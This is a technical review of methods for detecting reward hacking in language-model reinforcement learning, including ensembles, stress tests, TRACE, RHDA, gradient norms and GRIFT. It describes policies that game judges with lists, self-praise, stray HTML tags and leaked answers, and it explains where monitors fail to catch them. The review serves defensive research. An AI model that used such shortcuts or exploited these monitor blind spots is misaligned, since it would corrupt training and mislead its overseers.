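The reward models agreed less once a policy was trained against one of them. Every 2,000 steps, the researchers sampled five summaries for each validation prompt and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. The rank correlation fell during training, especially when the KL penalty was weak. It was also much lower for pairs with different pretraining seeds than for pairs that shared one.

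A team could plot this correlation in an ordinary run, because it requires no gold reward. Reward models have no fixed zero point, so the raw spread of their scores is hard to interpret. Ranking the answers avoids this problem. Eisenstein and colleagues addressed it by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

A falling correlation between two reward models' scores is hard to interpret. Reward models disagree more on any text unlike their training data, whether the policy writes such text because it has improved or because it has learned a shortcut. They also disagree a lot to begin with. Two models with different pretraining seeds chose different best answers from a set of 16 more than half the time.

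Eisenstein and colleagues mainly used the ensemble as the reward itself, taking the mean or median of five scores. When they used the largest reward models to pick the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with five that shared a pretraining seed, and 90% with five that had different pretraining seeds. Overoptimization in reinforcement learning was also rarest with different pretraining seeds.

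Training against an ensemble did not prevent every shortcut. The researchers trained one policy against each of the ensemble's five members and another against their average. On a set of assistant conversations, the policies trained against three of the members and the one trained against the average wrote about half of their answers as lists. Lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data, so counting them would not have revealed the bias. On another task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of summaries. When the reward was factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

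Ensembles tend to estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers but underestimate it far from the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves into a region where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction. A monitor based on disagreement would not detect this, because the members agree.

A scorer with different training can reveal more reward hacking. The researchers graded their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had never seen them, and PaLM 2 revealed more. But using models from different developers isn't always enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained on the average verdict of itself and three frozen models, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator,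 but accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first, then declined while the reward kept rising. The average can rise because the policy exploits only one of the four evaluators, so this result doesn't show whether the spread between their verdicts would have given a warning.

### Comparing the policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues, whose agents learned to stop a car on a highway ramp, proposed comparing behavior instead of scores. They assume that a team has a *trusted policy*, one that people have checked and found acceptable, if not especially good. Their benchmark, Polynomaly, works like this:

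1. Run the policy under suspicion in its environment.
2. At regular intervals, record the probabilities it gives to its possible actions.
3. Compute the probabilities that the trusted policy would give in the same situation.
4. Measure the distance between the two distributions, then take the mean or the range over the whole run.

One of the distances is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that compares each distribution with their average $M$:

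$$\text{JSD}(P \| Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \| M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \| M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

The other is the Hellinger distance, which serves the same purpose. The table gives the chance that each detector ranked a problematic policy above an acceptable one, so a score of 50% is no better than guessing.

| Task and fault in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
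|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 10 (7) | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 16 (9) | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of travel time | 23 (7) | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 12 (9) | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Epidemic policy, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

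Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task, and the best detector varied by task. The samples are also very small. In the first row, seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones form only 21 pairs, so reversing the order of one pair would change a score by almost five points.

Like KL divergence, the distance also grows when the policy improves. For a language model, the obvious trusted policy is the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, and the distance from it measures much the same thing as the KL curve. A later checkpoint would be a closer comparison, but someone would have to check that it hadn't already learned the shortcut.

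These tests, like the phase transitions, compared finished policies of different sizes. In a separate experiment, Pan and colleagues varied the number of training steps. They trained an agent to play the Atari game Riverraid with a proxy reward that put too little weight on flying smoothly. The proxy and true rewards rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. Pan and colleagues didn't test whether the distance from a trusted policy would have detected that turning point.

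### Changing the format and scoring again

If bullets earned an answer its high score, removing them should lower the score even though the advice is the same. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, built a monitor on this idea. For each answer $y$ with a judge's score $J(y)$, the Evaluator Stress Test does the following:

1. Write five versions with a different format, for example by removing headers or turning paragraphs into bullets, while keeping the length within 5%.
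2. Write five versions with different content in the same format, by paraphrasing the answer or extracting its key information.
3. Use automatic checks to discard versions whose meaning has drifted from the original.
4. Score the remaining versions and compute the average drop in score for each kind, $\Delta_{\text{fmt}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$.
5. Flag the answer if the format accounts for most of the total drop:

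$$G(y) = \frac{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}(y)}{\Delta_{\text{fmt}}(y) + \Delta_{\text{cnt}}(y) + \epsilon} > 0.6$$

In one legitimate summary, changing the format lowered the score by 0.08 and changing the content lowered it by 0.15, so $G$ is about 0.35. In a repetitive summary full of bullets and headers, changing the format lowered the score by 0.31 and changing the content raised it by 0.12, so $G$ is about 1.6, although the paper defines it as lying between 0 and 1. The ratio becomes unstable when the two effects have opposite signs, as they did here, in the case the test is meant to catch.

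The content versions may also be a poor measure of how much the score depends on substance. They too must pass the checks on meaning, which means a version that passes has nearly the same substance as the original, so $\Delta_{\text{cnt}}$ may mostly reflect which wording the judge scores higher.

Akter and colleagues combine the test with two other detectors. One tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and the other looks for correct answers with invalid reasoning. They report *precision*, the share of alarms that are right, and *recall*, the share of true cases the system catches.

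| Setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in games and simulations | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Language models, headline figure | 74.2% | 78.6% |
| Language models, all tasks combined | 71.7% | 75.2% |

The headline figures for language models match the row for summaries judged by GPT-4, and the combined figures are slightly lower. The figures for games and simulations come from six other detectors, not from the perturbation test. Two of the six compare the proxy with the true reward, which a team wouldn't have during ordinary training. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same 78.4% and 81.7% for those six detectors alone.

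The perturbation test improved detection slightly on the language-model tasks. The full system's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.734, compared with 0.694 without the test. The lower score was close to the 0.687 for disagreement within an ensemble of reward models.

The perturbation check can only detect cues that the perturbations change. On its own, it caught 14% of confident false statements, 12% of cases of flattering agreement with the user and 18% of invented citations, because reformatting an answer leaves them unchanged. It should also miss a bias toward length, since the reformatted versions are about as long as the original. If someone has already thought of a cue, scoring an answer with and without it works even when the cue is still rare.

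### What the three-checkpoint warning measures

In runs with ten checkpoints, Akter and colleagues report a median warning of three checkpoints before the one at which human raters preferred the policy's answers less than half the time. That checkpoint comes much later than the onset of a shortcut under any definition based on prevalence, and a policy that improves overall despite a shortcut, as two did on CHERRL's medical questions, may never reach it.

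In the example that the paper describes in detail, the warning came from a drop in the correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, and again not from the perturbations. The policy learned to summarize posts with GPT-4 as judge, and the correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. The alarm went off at the fourth checkpoint, when the drop reached 0.15. With Llama-3-70B as judge, it went off at the third. A team with human ratings at every checkpoint could watch those ratings directly instead. The published protocol reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and allows no alarms during them, so it's unclear how these two alarms could have occurred.

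A policy can exploit its proxy reward while that reward still correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation at an early checkpoint and at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. It was lower at the second, but still clearly positive in most cases where hacking occurred.

At its standard settings, the system wrongly flags 6.2% of legitimate answers. People had labeled about 17% of the test answers as gaming the judge. If the shortcut were still rare and only 2% of answers gamed the judge, the same published error rates would make about four out of five flags false.

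The system intervenes only when more than 10% of a batch is flagged, which would happen on average when about 5% of answers use the shortcut. An alarm at that point would be useful because it would come before onset under any of the three definitions. But with batches of 100 answers, a clean checkpoint would cross the line by chance almost 5% of the time, and more than a third of clean ten-checkpoint runs would cross it at least once. In a separate test on genuine improvements, the false-alarm rate was only 3.2%, and at that rate chance crossings would be rare. The alarm's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, which a team would have to measure on its own task.

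### Cutting the reasoning short

Many models write out a *chain of thought*, a stretch of reasoning, before they answer. A common way to look for cheating is to have another language model read this text, but a policy can copy a leaked answer and still write a plausible derivation above it. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, check instead whether the policy needed the reasoning. Their method, TRACE, has four steps:

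1. Cut the chain of thought off at several points, for example after 10%, 20% and 30% of its length.
2. At each point, insert the markers that end the reasoning and make the policy answer immediately.
3. Average the proxy reward of those answers. For mathematics, the researchers sampled five answers per point.
4. Plot the average against the share of reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve.

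With $\bar{r}(u)$ for the average reward after a fraction $u$ of the reasoning, the score is

$$\text{TRACE} = \int_0^1 \bar{r}(u)\,du$$

Suppose a policy that solves the problem passes the check 10% of the time for the first four fifths of its reasoning and 90% of the time after that. Its score is $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$. A policy that copies the answer from the prompt might pass 90% of the time from the start and score 0.9. Both pass equally often after the full reasoning, so the ordinary reward curve doesn't distinguish them.

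The alarm threshold is the policy's average score before training. Wang, Joshi and colleagues argue that this is high enough, even though some honest answers always score above an average, because the untrained policy solves mainly the easiest problems, which take little reasoning. A policy that needs even less reasoning on harder problems is suspicious.

The TRACE paper tests its method on four planted loopholes, two in math and two in programming. In one math loophole, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and in the other, the check accepted any negative number. In one programming loophole, the prompt contained a solution, and in the other, the check accepted any code with the keyword "else". To label which answers were copied, the researchers gave the policy a wrong hint and checked whether it then failed.

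In the main test with leaked answers in mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 score close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter language model that read the reasoning leveled off near 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6, and a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning scored below 0.1. TRACE also passed 0.8 when only a quarter of the training problems, all from one source, contained leaked answers. The TRACE scores of successive checkpoints rose sharply when the policy began to exploit the leak and stayed flat in a run without a leak. The length of the reasoning and the KL divergence changed in much the same way in both runs.

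The method can also help find an unknown loophole. The researchers divided answers into two clusters by TRACE score and asked a language model how the clusters differed, and it identified the problem numbers. The approach failed when they formed the clusters using the reasoning-reading model's verdicts instead.

### Why TRACE suits leaked answers

TRACE is less useful for detecting style cues than leaked answers, because a style cue is usually added to the answer and doesn't replace the reasoning. Suppose a judge pays a bonus of 0.5 for self-praise, and the policy praises itself in a share $p$ of its answers, regardless of how much reasoning came first. The average reward then rises by $0.5p$ at every cutoff, and so does the TRACE score. The ordinary reward curve rises by the same amount, so TRACE adds no information. The same is true of a bonus for long or bulleted answers. On a task such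 as advising someone about a squeaky bicycle chain, the policy may also not need to reason at all, so its TRACE score would be high before it learned any shortcut.

The minus sign and the keyword "else" are also superficial cues, but each earned the full reward on its own. When the model is forced to answer early, any answer with a minus sign passes the check, whatever the number is. TRACE therefore seems to work when a cue can earn the full reward without the model doing the task, and to add little when the cue only earns a bonus, as most biases in reward models and AI judges do.

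The method also fails in other cases. The smallest model in the programming test learned to write "else" without any reasoning, so there was no reasoning to cut short. On multiple-choice questions and some puzzles, models tended to rely less on their reasoning, perhaps because they could guess. A policy that learns to keep writing after it has found the answer will also get a higher score without cheating. Wang, Joshi and colleagues suggest correcting for this by measuring how much the score rises on questions known to have no loophole. If the untrained policy already uses leaked answers, the threshold starts too high, which makes the method less sensitive.

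A shortcut that takes some effort may be easier to find by reading. When the researchers replaced the leaked number with a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 for 12, the policy took longer to learn the shortcut, but the 72-billion-parameter reader caught it more easily because the calculation appeared in the text. Reading and truncation therefore miss different shortcuts, which is a reason to use both.

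### An agent that reads the training log

A friendly closing line in medical answers is suspicious when almost no answers had it at step 20 and most have it at step 200, even though it looks harmless in any single answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues, who developed CHERRL, built the Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) to compare answers across training in this way. RHDA is a language model with tools for reading rollouts, counting patterns, running Python code and keeping track of hypotheses. The log it reads contains each rollout's training step, prompt, output and proxy score, along with the grading criteria. It can't see the clean score or any information about the planted bias.

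In the successful runs that the researchers examined, the agent worked roughly as follows:

1. Sample rollouts from early, middle and late in training, and look for differences.
2. Propose a possible shortcut, such as ending with "feel free" to ask more.
3. Count it at widely spaced steps to find where it starts to rise.
4. Check more steps within that region to narrow down the onset.
5. Report the onset with supporting evidence, or finish without an alarm if no hypothesis holds up.

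The table below compares RHDA with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, and with a simpler monitor that judged each sampled step separately. The monitor read three rollouts, including their reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. All three systems used the same underlying model, Qwen3.5-plus.

| Run | Reference onset (range) | RHDA | Claude Code | Single-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
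| HealthBench, tone | 68 (68–79) | 75 | 91 | missed |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 (91–95) | 86 | 96 | missed |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 (115–161) | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 | 474 | missed |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| Total error in steps | | 120 | 198 | 217 over three runs |

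The best version of RHDA was off by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The slowly spreading format shortcut accounted for 82 of those steps, though RHDA's estimate there was still within the range of plausible onsets. Measured by distance from the plausible range, its total error was 11 steps. Claude Code with other models was off by 269 to 420 steps in total. The version of Claude Code in the table uses the same model as RHDA, so RHDA's specialized tools and procedure probably account for much of the difference between them.

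The single-step monitor missed all three medical shortcuts. With the proxy scores added, it missed the same three runs, and its total error on the others rose to 300 steps. Its estimates also varied widely between repeated trials on the same run, with a typical spread of about 160 steps, compared with about 8 for RHDA. Small samples are part of the problem, since three random rollouts include a cue only 41% of the time when 16% of answers contain it. The monitor also sees each step in isolation, so it can't detect that a harmless-looking phrase has spread to every answer.

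RHDA dated the shortcuts more accurately than it identified them. It mistook the lexical shortcut on HealthBench for longer answers, although its evidence included the right phrase, and it labeled the tone shortcut as padding with commentary. A team that relied on the first diagnosis and corrected the judge for length might leave the real bias in place.

These results are for finding an onset after a run has finished. The agent had the log of the whole run, so it could learn what the shortcut looked like from late rollouts, where it was common, and then trace it back. Those late rollouts don't exist yet during a live run. In one earlier trial with a different model, the agent compared only the first and last checkpoints. It recognized the hacking but dated the onset to step 631, where it had seen the shortcut, instead of step 116.

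Running the agent every 20 steps of a 500-step training run would cost little more than a dollar, since one analysis cost about five cents. Its accuracy as a live alarm is unknown. Each test run had one planted bias, whereas a real judge may have several that spread at the same time. Every test run also contained hacking, so the results can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, and checking a clean run 25 times would give the agent 25 chances to raise a false alarm.

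## What gradients reveal

Training software computes a gradient at every update, so a team can monitor gradients without building a second scorer. A gradient is a vector with one entry for each of the policy's weights, and each entry gives the direction and strength of the push on that weight. Most training software already logs the length of this vector for a whole batch, called the *gradient norm*. A team can also compute a separate gradient for each rollout and compare their directions. Two answers that depend on the same calculations inside the network should push the weights in similar directions, which could help separate honest answers from ones that use a shortcut.

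### Why a steep reward may be a wrong one

The case for watching the norm comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who argue that reward hacking often takes a policy to a *sharp* maximum, where a slight change in the weights makes the average reward fall quickly. At a *flat* maximum, the same change costs little. Their argument has three steps:

1. Keeping the gradient norm small steers training toward flat maxima, because the norm limits how much the average reward can change when the weights move a short distance.
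2. At a flat maximum, the policy rarely writes two nearly identical answers with very different scores. A small change in the weights replaces some answers with close neighbors, and if those neighbors often scored much lower, the average reward would drop.
3. Two nearly identical answers should be about equally good. A scorer that puts them far apart must be wrong about at least one.

The third step gives a lower limit on the scorer's error:

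$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; 2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P$$

The left side is how much the proxy's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the true reward's. $P$ is the share of the policy's answer pairs in which the two answers are within distance $\delta$ of each other but differ by more than $K$ in proxy score. $L$ is the most the true reward can change per unit of distance.

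Suppose a stray HTML tag adds 2 points to an answer's score without affecting its quality, so that $L\delta$ is zero. If a tenth of all pairs differ in this way, the excess loss is at least 0.029. For the 0.2-point bonus on bulleted advice about a bicycle chain, the lower bound is only 0.0005. The theory is therefore much more informative about large, abrupt errors than about mild preferences.

The argument shows that flatness makes one kind of error rarer and that this kind of error makes the scorer less accurate. It doesn't show that a high norm means the scorer is wrong or that a low norm means it is right, so it doesn't justify using the norm as an alarm. The proof also assumes continuous outputs with Gaussian noise, whereas language models choose discrete tokens, and it requires a measure of distance between answers that reflects their meaning.

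### The norm in two kinds of run

Ackermann and colleagues tested the idea on a billion-parameter policy as it learned to summarize Reddit posts. A larger reward model served as the gold standard. They compared the gradient norm with two other measurements during training. To measure sharpness, they tried 32 small random changes to the weights and recorded the largest drop in average reward. To measure the proxy's accuracy, they used the gold model to label pairs of the policy's current answers and computed the proxy's loss on them.

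The run used *reference resets*, in which the training program periodically replaced the frozen reference copy in the KL penalty with the current policy. Each reset left the policy free to move again. The gradient norm spiked and the reward climbed quickly, then the reward leveled off and the norm fell, along with sharpness and the proxy's loss. The norm therefore tracked the reward model's accuracy, at least within this run.

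But those spikes came at the start of productive learning. Training with resets produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time, compared with 62.2% for ordinary GRPO. An alarm that halted training whenever the gradient norm jumped would have interrupted the better run after every reset.

In the second kind of run, a small model trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, learned to exploit an AI judge. The model added extra brackets and made-up HTML tags, which caused the judge to give high marks. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy on test problems peaked early and then collapsed. The gradient norm rose as the hacking began. The judge's error fits the theory well, since a few stray symbols changed the score a great deal. The result shows that the gradient norm and the judge's scores rose at the same time, but not that the norm gave advance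 warning.

### Penalizing the norm

Ackermann and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent hacking, so they added the squared gradient norm to the training objective as a penalty. This is *gradient regularization*. Computing the penalty's own gradient exactly would be expensive, so they approximate it:

1. Compute the ordinary gradient $g$ of the loss on a batch.
2. Move the weights a small distance $\varepsilon g$ in the direction that makes the loss worse, and compute the gradient $g'$ there on the same rollouts.
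3. Return to the original weights and update them with

$$g + \gamma\,\frac{g' - g}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. In the mathematics experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the expression reduces to $g'$. Apart from clipping, the policy simply learned from the gradient at a slightly worsened copy of itself. The extra calculation is cheap next to sampling. In one setup, generating the answers took 7.4 seconds per step, and regularization lengthened the update from 60 to 150 milliseconds.

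The table shows accuracy on GSM8K test problems.

| Reward | Policy size | Before training | No regularization | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule-based check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

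With the judge, gradient regularization kept the larger model from collapsing and nearly doubled the smaller model's accuracy. Only the smaller model's results average several runs (three per method). The researchers also didn't tune the KL penalty for this task, and tuning it might have narrowed the gap. Still, the experiment supports a causal link between steepness and this kind of hacking, which the curves alone couldn't establish.

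Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, found a related pattern in image generation. They trained Stable Diffusion against one preference model and measured the reward's sharpness, meaning how far that model's score fell when they slightly changed the images in the direction that lowered it most. As sharpness increased, two other preference models scored the images lower, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67. These correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because two quantities that both drift during a run will often be strongly correlated. Sharpness here is a property of the reward model, not of the policy's weights, so a team that can differentiate its reward model could track sharpness separately from the gradient norm.

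### The norm as an alarm

The two-behavior model suggests that a shortcut would raise the gradient norm too late. In that model, the push on a cue is about 25 times larger at 50% prevalence than at 1%. If this push, at its strongest, were as large as the rest of the gradient and at right angles to it, the norm would change as follows.

| Prevalence of the cue | Increase in the gradient norm |
|---|---|
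| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 90% | 6% |

On this account, the gradient norm rises while the policy learns the shortcut and falls once it has learned it. A team might mistake that drop for a sign that training has stabilized.

Sampling noise makes the early rise even harder to see. The logged norm comes from a batch of $N$ rollouts, and if $V$ is the total variance of a single rollout's gradient, then

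$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g}\|^2 = \|\nabla J\|^2 + \frac{V}{N}$$

when the rollouts are independent. The second term can be large even when the policy has nothing left to learn.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so a group contributes an update of roughly the same scale whenever its rewards differ, and nothing when they are all equal. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, rewarded a nonsense word during GRPO training and found that the size of a step's gradient mostly reflected how many groups had differing rewards. With a pass-or-fail check, the gradient norm could therefore rise because the policy had begun to solve problems that it used to fail every time. If a judge gives finely graded scores instead, rewards already differ in nearly every group, so a new cue might hardly affect the norm.

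The normal gradient norm also depends on the training algorithm. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which introduces an alternative to GRPO, reports that the new method's gradient norm spiked during learning and then fell almost to zero, while GRPO's stayed high even after its error rate had leveled off. A threshold set for one method would therefore not work for the other.

Practitioners watch the gradient norm, but mostly for runs that break down. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists norm spikes among the signs that appear 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks, but in reward hacking the curve may never break.

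Even for breakdowns, the gradient norm can be a late signal. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a model that learned to use a search tool. From about step 60, its correct answers became steadily less probable while the reward rose, but the norm stayed stable until the collapse began around step 120. Another common cause of breakdowns is a mismatch between the software that samples answers and the software that trains on them. *Probing RLVR training instability through the lens of objective-level hacking* (2026) found that this mismatch became visible before the norm changed unusually. An alarm based on the norm would eventually catch such faults, but a team looking for shortcuts would have to count those alerts as false alarms.

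### Why a low norm isn't reassuring

Ackermann and colleagues warn that a scorer could have maxima that are flat but wrong, in which case monitoring the norm could mislead and penalizing it could even cause hacking. They didn't see this in their experiments. A smooth preference for length may be such a case, though this is an inference from their theory and they didn't test it. If a reward model adds a little to the score for every extra sentence, similar answers get similar scores. The policy can then keep raising its score by padding its answers without ever reaching a sharp peak.

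Longer answers can also reduce the gradient norm directly. Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, computed the gradient of each answer's average loss per token. Its norm was about 180 for 250-token answers and about 90 for 1,000-token answers. The norm is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the answer's length because the contributions of different tokens partly cancel out.

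Wen and colleagues used a low gradient norm as the reward itself, multiplying the norm by the square root of the answer's length because it otherwise falls as answers get longer. Without this correction, a model with 3 billion parameters wrote increasingly long answers, and its GSM8K accuracy was 0.08% instead of 81.8%. A 7-billion-parameter model lost less than one percentage point. Their norm leaves out the advantages that weight each answer in a real policy update, so these results don't apply exactly to the norms logged in ordinary training. But the original version of GRPO also averages over the tokens in each answer, so a model that learned to write longer answers could lower the logged norm while its answers got worse.

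The gradient can be small for reasons unrelated to the reward model's accuracy. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the gradient becomes small when the reward model gives similar scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. Learning is therefore slow when the gaps between scores are tiny, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly, and a model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can still produce large gradients. A team could partly control for this by plotting the gradient norm alongside the variance of the reward.

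### A fingerprint for each rollout

The direction of a rollout's gradient contains far more information than its size. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, use it to sort rollouts from a single checkpoint. Their method, GRIFT, works like this:

1. Run a set of rollouts through the policy and find the five layers that change the internal activations most, judging by the cosine similarity between each layer's activations and those of the layer before.
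2. Attach *adapters* to those layers. An adapter is a small set of extra weights, so computing gradients for it is much cheaper than for the whole network.
3. For each rollout, compute the gradient of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ with respect to the adapter weights. This is the change that would make the policy more or less likely to write that answer to that prompt, and it doesn't depend on the reward.
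4. Multiply the gradient by a fixed random matrix to compress it to 1,024 numbers, which roughly preserves the angles between rollouts. Then scale it to length one.
5. Split these *fingerprints* into two clusters.
6. Inspect the 16 rollouts nearest the center of each cluster, and label the cluster with more honest-looking examples as non-hacking and the other as hacking.

In the experiments, a strong language model played the part of the human inspector. It didn't know what the loophole was. Every rollout then gets a score based on its squared distances $d^+$ and $d^-$ from the centers of the non-hacking and hacking clusters:

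$$S = \frac{e^{-d^-}}{e^{-d^+} + e^{-d^-}}$$

Under the formula, a rollout close to the hacking cluster has a small $d^-$ and so a high score. A high score is therefore a sign of hacking, although the paper's introduction describes high scores as a sign of honest answers.

GRIFT can't rely on the gradient norm, because its fourth step discards it. The norm would have helped little anyway, since on mathematics problems at step 5 it averaged 0.23 for hacking answers and 0.24 for honest ones. These are the norms of single answers, without their rewards, so they don't contradict the rise that Ackermann and colleagues saw across whole batches.

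### How well GRIFT worked

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested GRIFT on three tasks. In mathematics and programming, the prompts contained leaked answers, and the researchers identified hacking by changing the hint, as in the TRACE experiments. The third task used multiple-choice logic questions from law school entrance exams, where a model can earn the reward by guessing. On these questions, GPT-5 judged whether the model's reasoning supported its answer.

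On logic questions and programming problems, GRIFT reached F1 scores of about 0.8. TRACE, which measures how early the policy can give a rewarded answer, scored about 0.6 on both. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 0.4 on logic and 0.1 on programming. On mathematics, TRACE reached at most 0.53 in the early checkpoints and the language model at most 0.43. The table shows GRIFT's mathematics results, along with those of similar clusters built from hidden activations or text embeddings. The last two columns give the share of answers in each GRIFT cluster that passed the changed-hint test.

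| Step | F1, GRIFT | F1, hidden activations | F1, text embeddings | Honest answers in "non-hacking" cluster | Honest answers in "hacking" cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 80% | 36% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 82% | 34% |
| 15 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 75% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 47% | 4.5% |

By step 20, the model was hacking in 92% of its answers and the F1 score had fallen sharply. The clustering method tends to form groups of similar size, so it splits a large majority between them. A late failure is less of a problem than an early one, because by then a person would notice the shortcut by reading a few answers.

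The F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common hacking is. At step 5, 226 of 258 sampled answers to the logic questions were hacking, so flagging every answer as hacking would give an F1 score of 0.93. The makeup of the clusters is more informative. At step 5 on mathematics, 64% of the answers in the hacking cluster were hacking, compared with 20% in the other cluster. The clusters do differ, but more than a third of the flagged answers were honest.

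The step-5 results also don't show that GRIFT can find a rare shortcut. In a sample of mathematics answers from that checkpoint, 109 of 370 (29%) were already hacking. If only 1% of rollouts contained the cue, they would be too few to form one of two clusters, and the method would split the answers by something else, such as topic or difficulty.

The same problem would cause false alarms in a clean run, because GRIFT always produces two clusters and labels one of them as hacking. An inspector could decline to label either cluster as hacking, but the published procedure only compares the two. The procedure would need an extra rule, such as a minimum share of suspicious examples, and a test on runs without a loophole. Two clusters can also be too few. On the logic questions, a third cluster appeared by step 25, and GRIFT's F1 score fell from 0.83 at step 5 to 0.77.

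Computing time limits how often a team could run the check. It reportedly takes 2.8 minutes per sample with adapters on five layers and 10.2 minutes with adapters on every layer. At the five-layer rate, 500 rollouts would take nearly a day if processed one at a time.

### Using fingerprints to choose training data

A detector that makes many mistakes on individual answers can still improve a training set. Wang, Pham and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before hacking dominated, sampled new answers to the training problems and kept those that earned the reward. They then selected some of these answers with GRIFT, with TRACE or at random, and trained the model to imitate the selected answers. The table gives accuracy on the real task.

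| Training after the checkpoint | Mathematics | Programming | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| More reinforcement learning | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Imitation, random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Imitation, TRACE selection | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Imitation, GRIFT selection | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

GRIFT gave the best result on every task. On mathematics, 88% of the answers it selected passed the changed-hint test, compared with 71% for TRACE. Filtering recovered only part of the lost performance, since a model trained without the leaked answers reached 48.4% on mathematics and 36.5% on programming. The method also depends on stopping in time. The researchers chose a checkpoint knowing how the run would turn out, but a team in the middle of a run would not know this.

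### Would directions reveal a style cue?

Wang, Pham and colleagues tested leaked answers and guessable choices, both of which let a model skip solving the problem. Style cues usually don't let it skip that work, which also limits TRACE. An eight-token line of self-praise makes up less than 3% of a 300-token answer, so it may have little effect on the direction of the whole answer's gradient. Hacking and honest answers in their experiments had similar lengths, so GRIFT wasn't just sorting by length, but the experiments don't show whether it would detect a policy learning to pad its answers.

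Nautiyal's experiment comes closer to a style cue. Nautiyal tested a related question, whether gradients can identify the rollouts that taught a policy a habit. Nautiyal first showed a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a few examples linking the made-up word "frobnitz" to the reply "QZXBT". Then, during the first 200 steps of GRPO, half of the rollouts were eligible for a large bonus if they contained the reply. Nautiyal repeated the run with three random seeds.

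Gradients of whole answers gave unstable results. Nautiyal corrected for each answer's fluency, then measured how often the gradient's direction ranked an answer with the planted word above one without it. The models from the three seeds scored 49%, 62% and 63%, where 50% is chance. When the second model generated a fresh set of answers, its score fell from 62% to 53%. Before the correction, the average probability of an answer's tokens separated the two kinds of answer at least as well as any gradient method. GRIFT's gradients are also computed from token probabilities, so fluency might explain some of its success too. Its published checks compare the answers' length and gradient norm but not their fluency.

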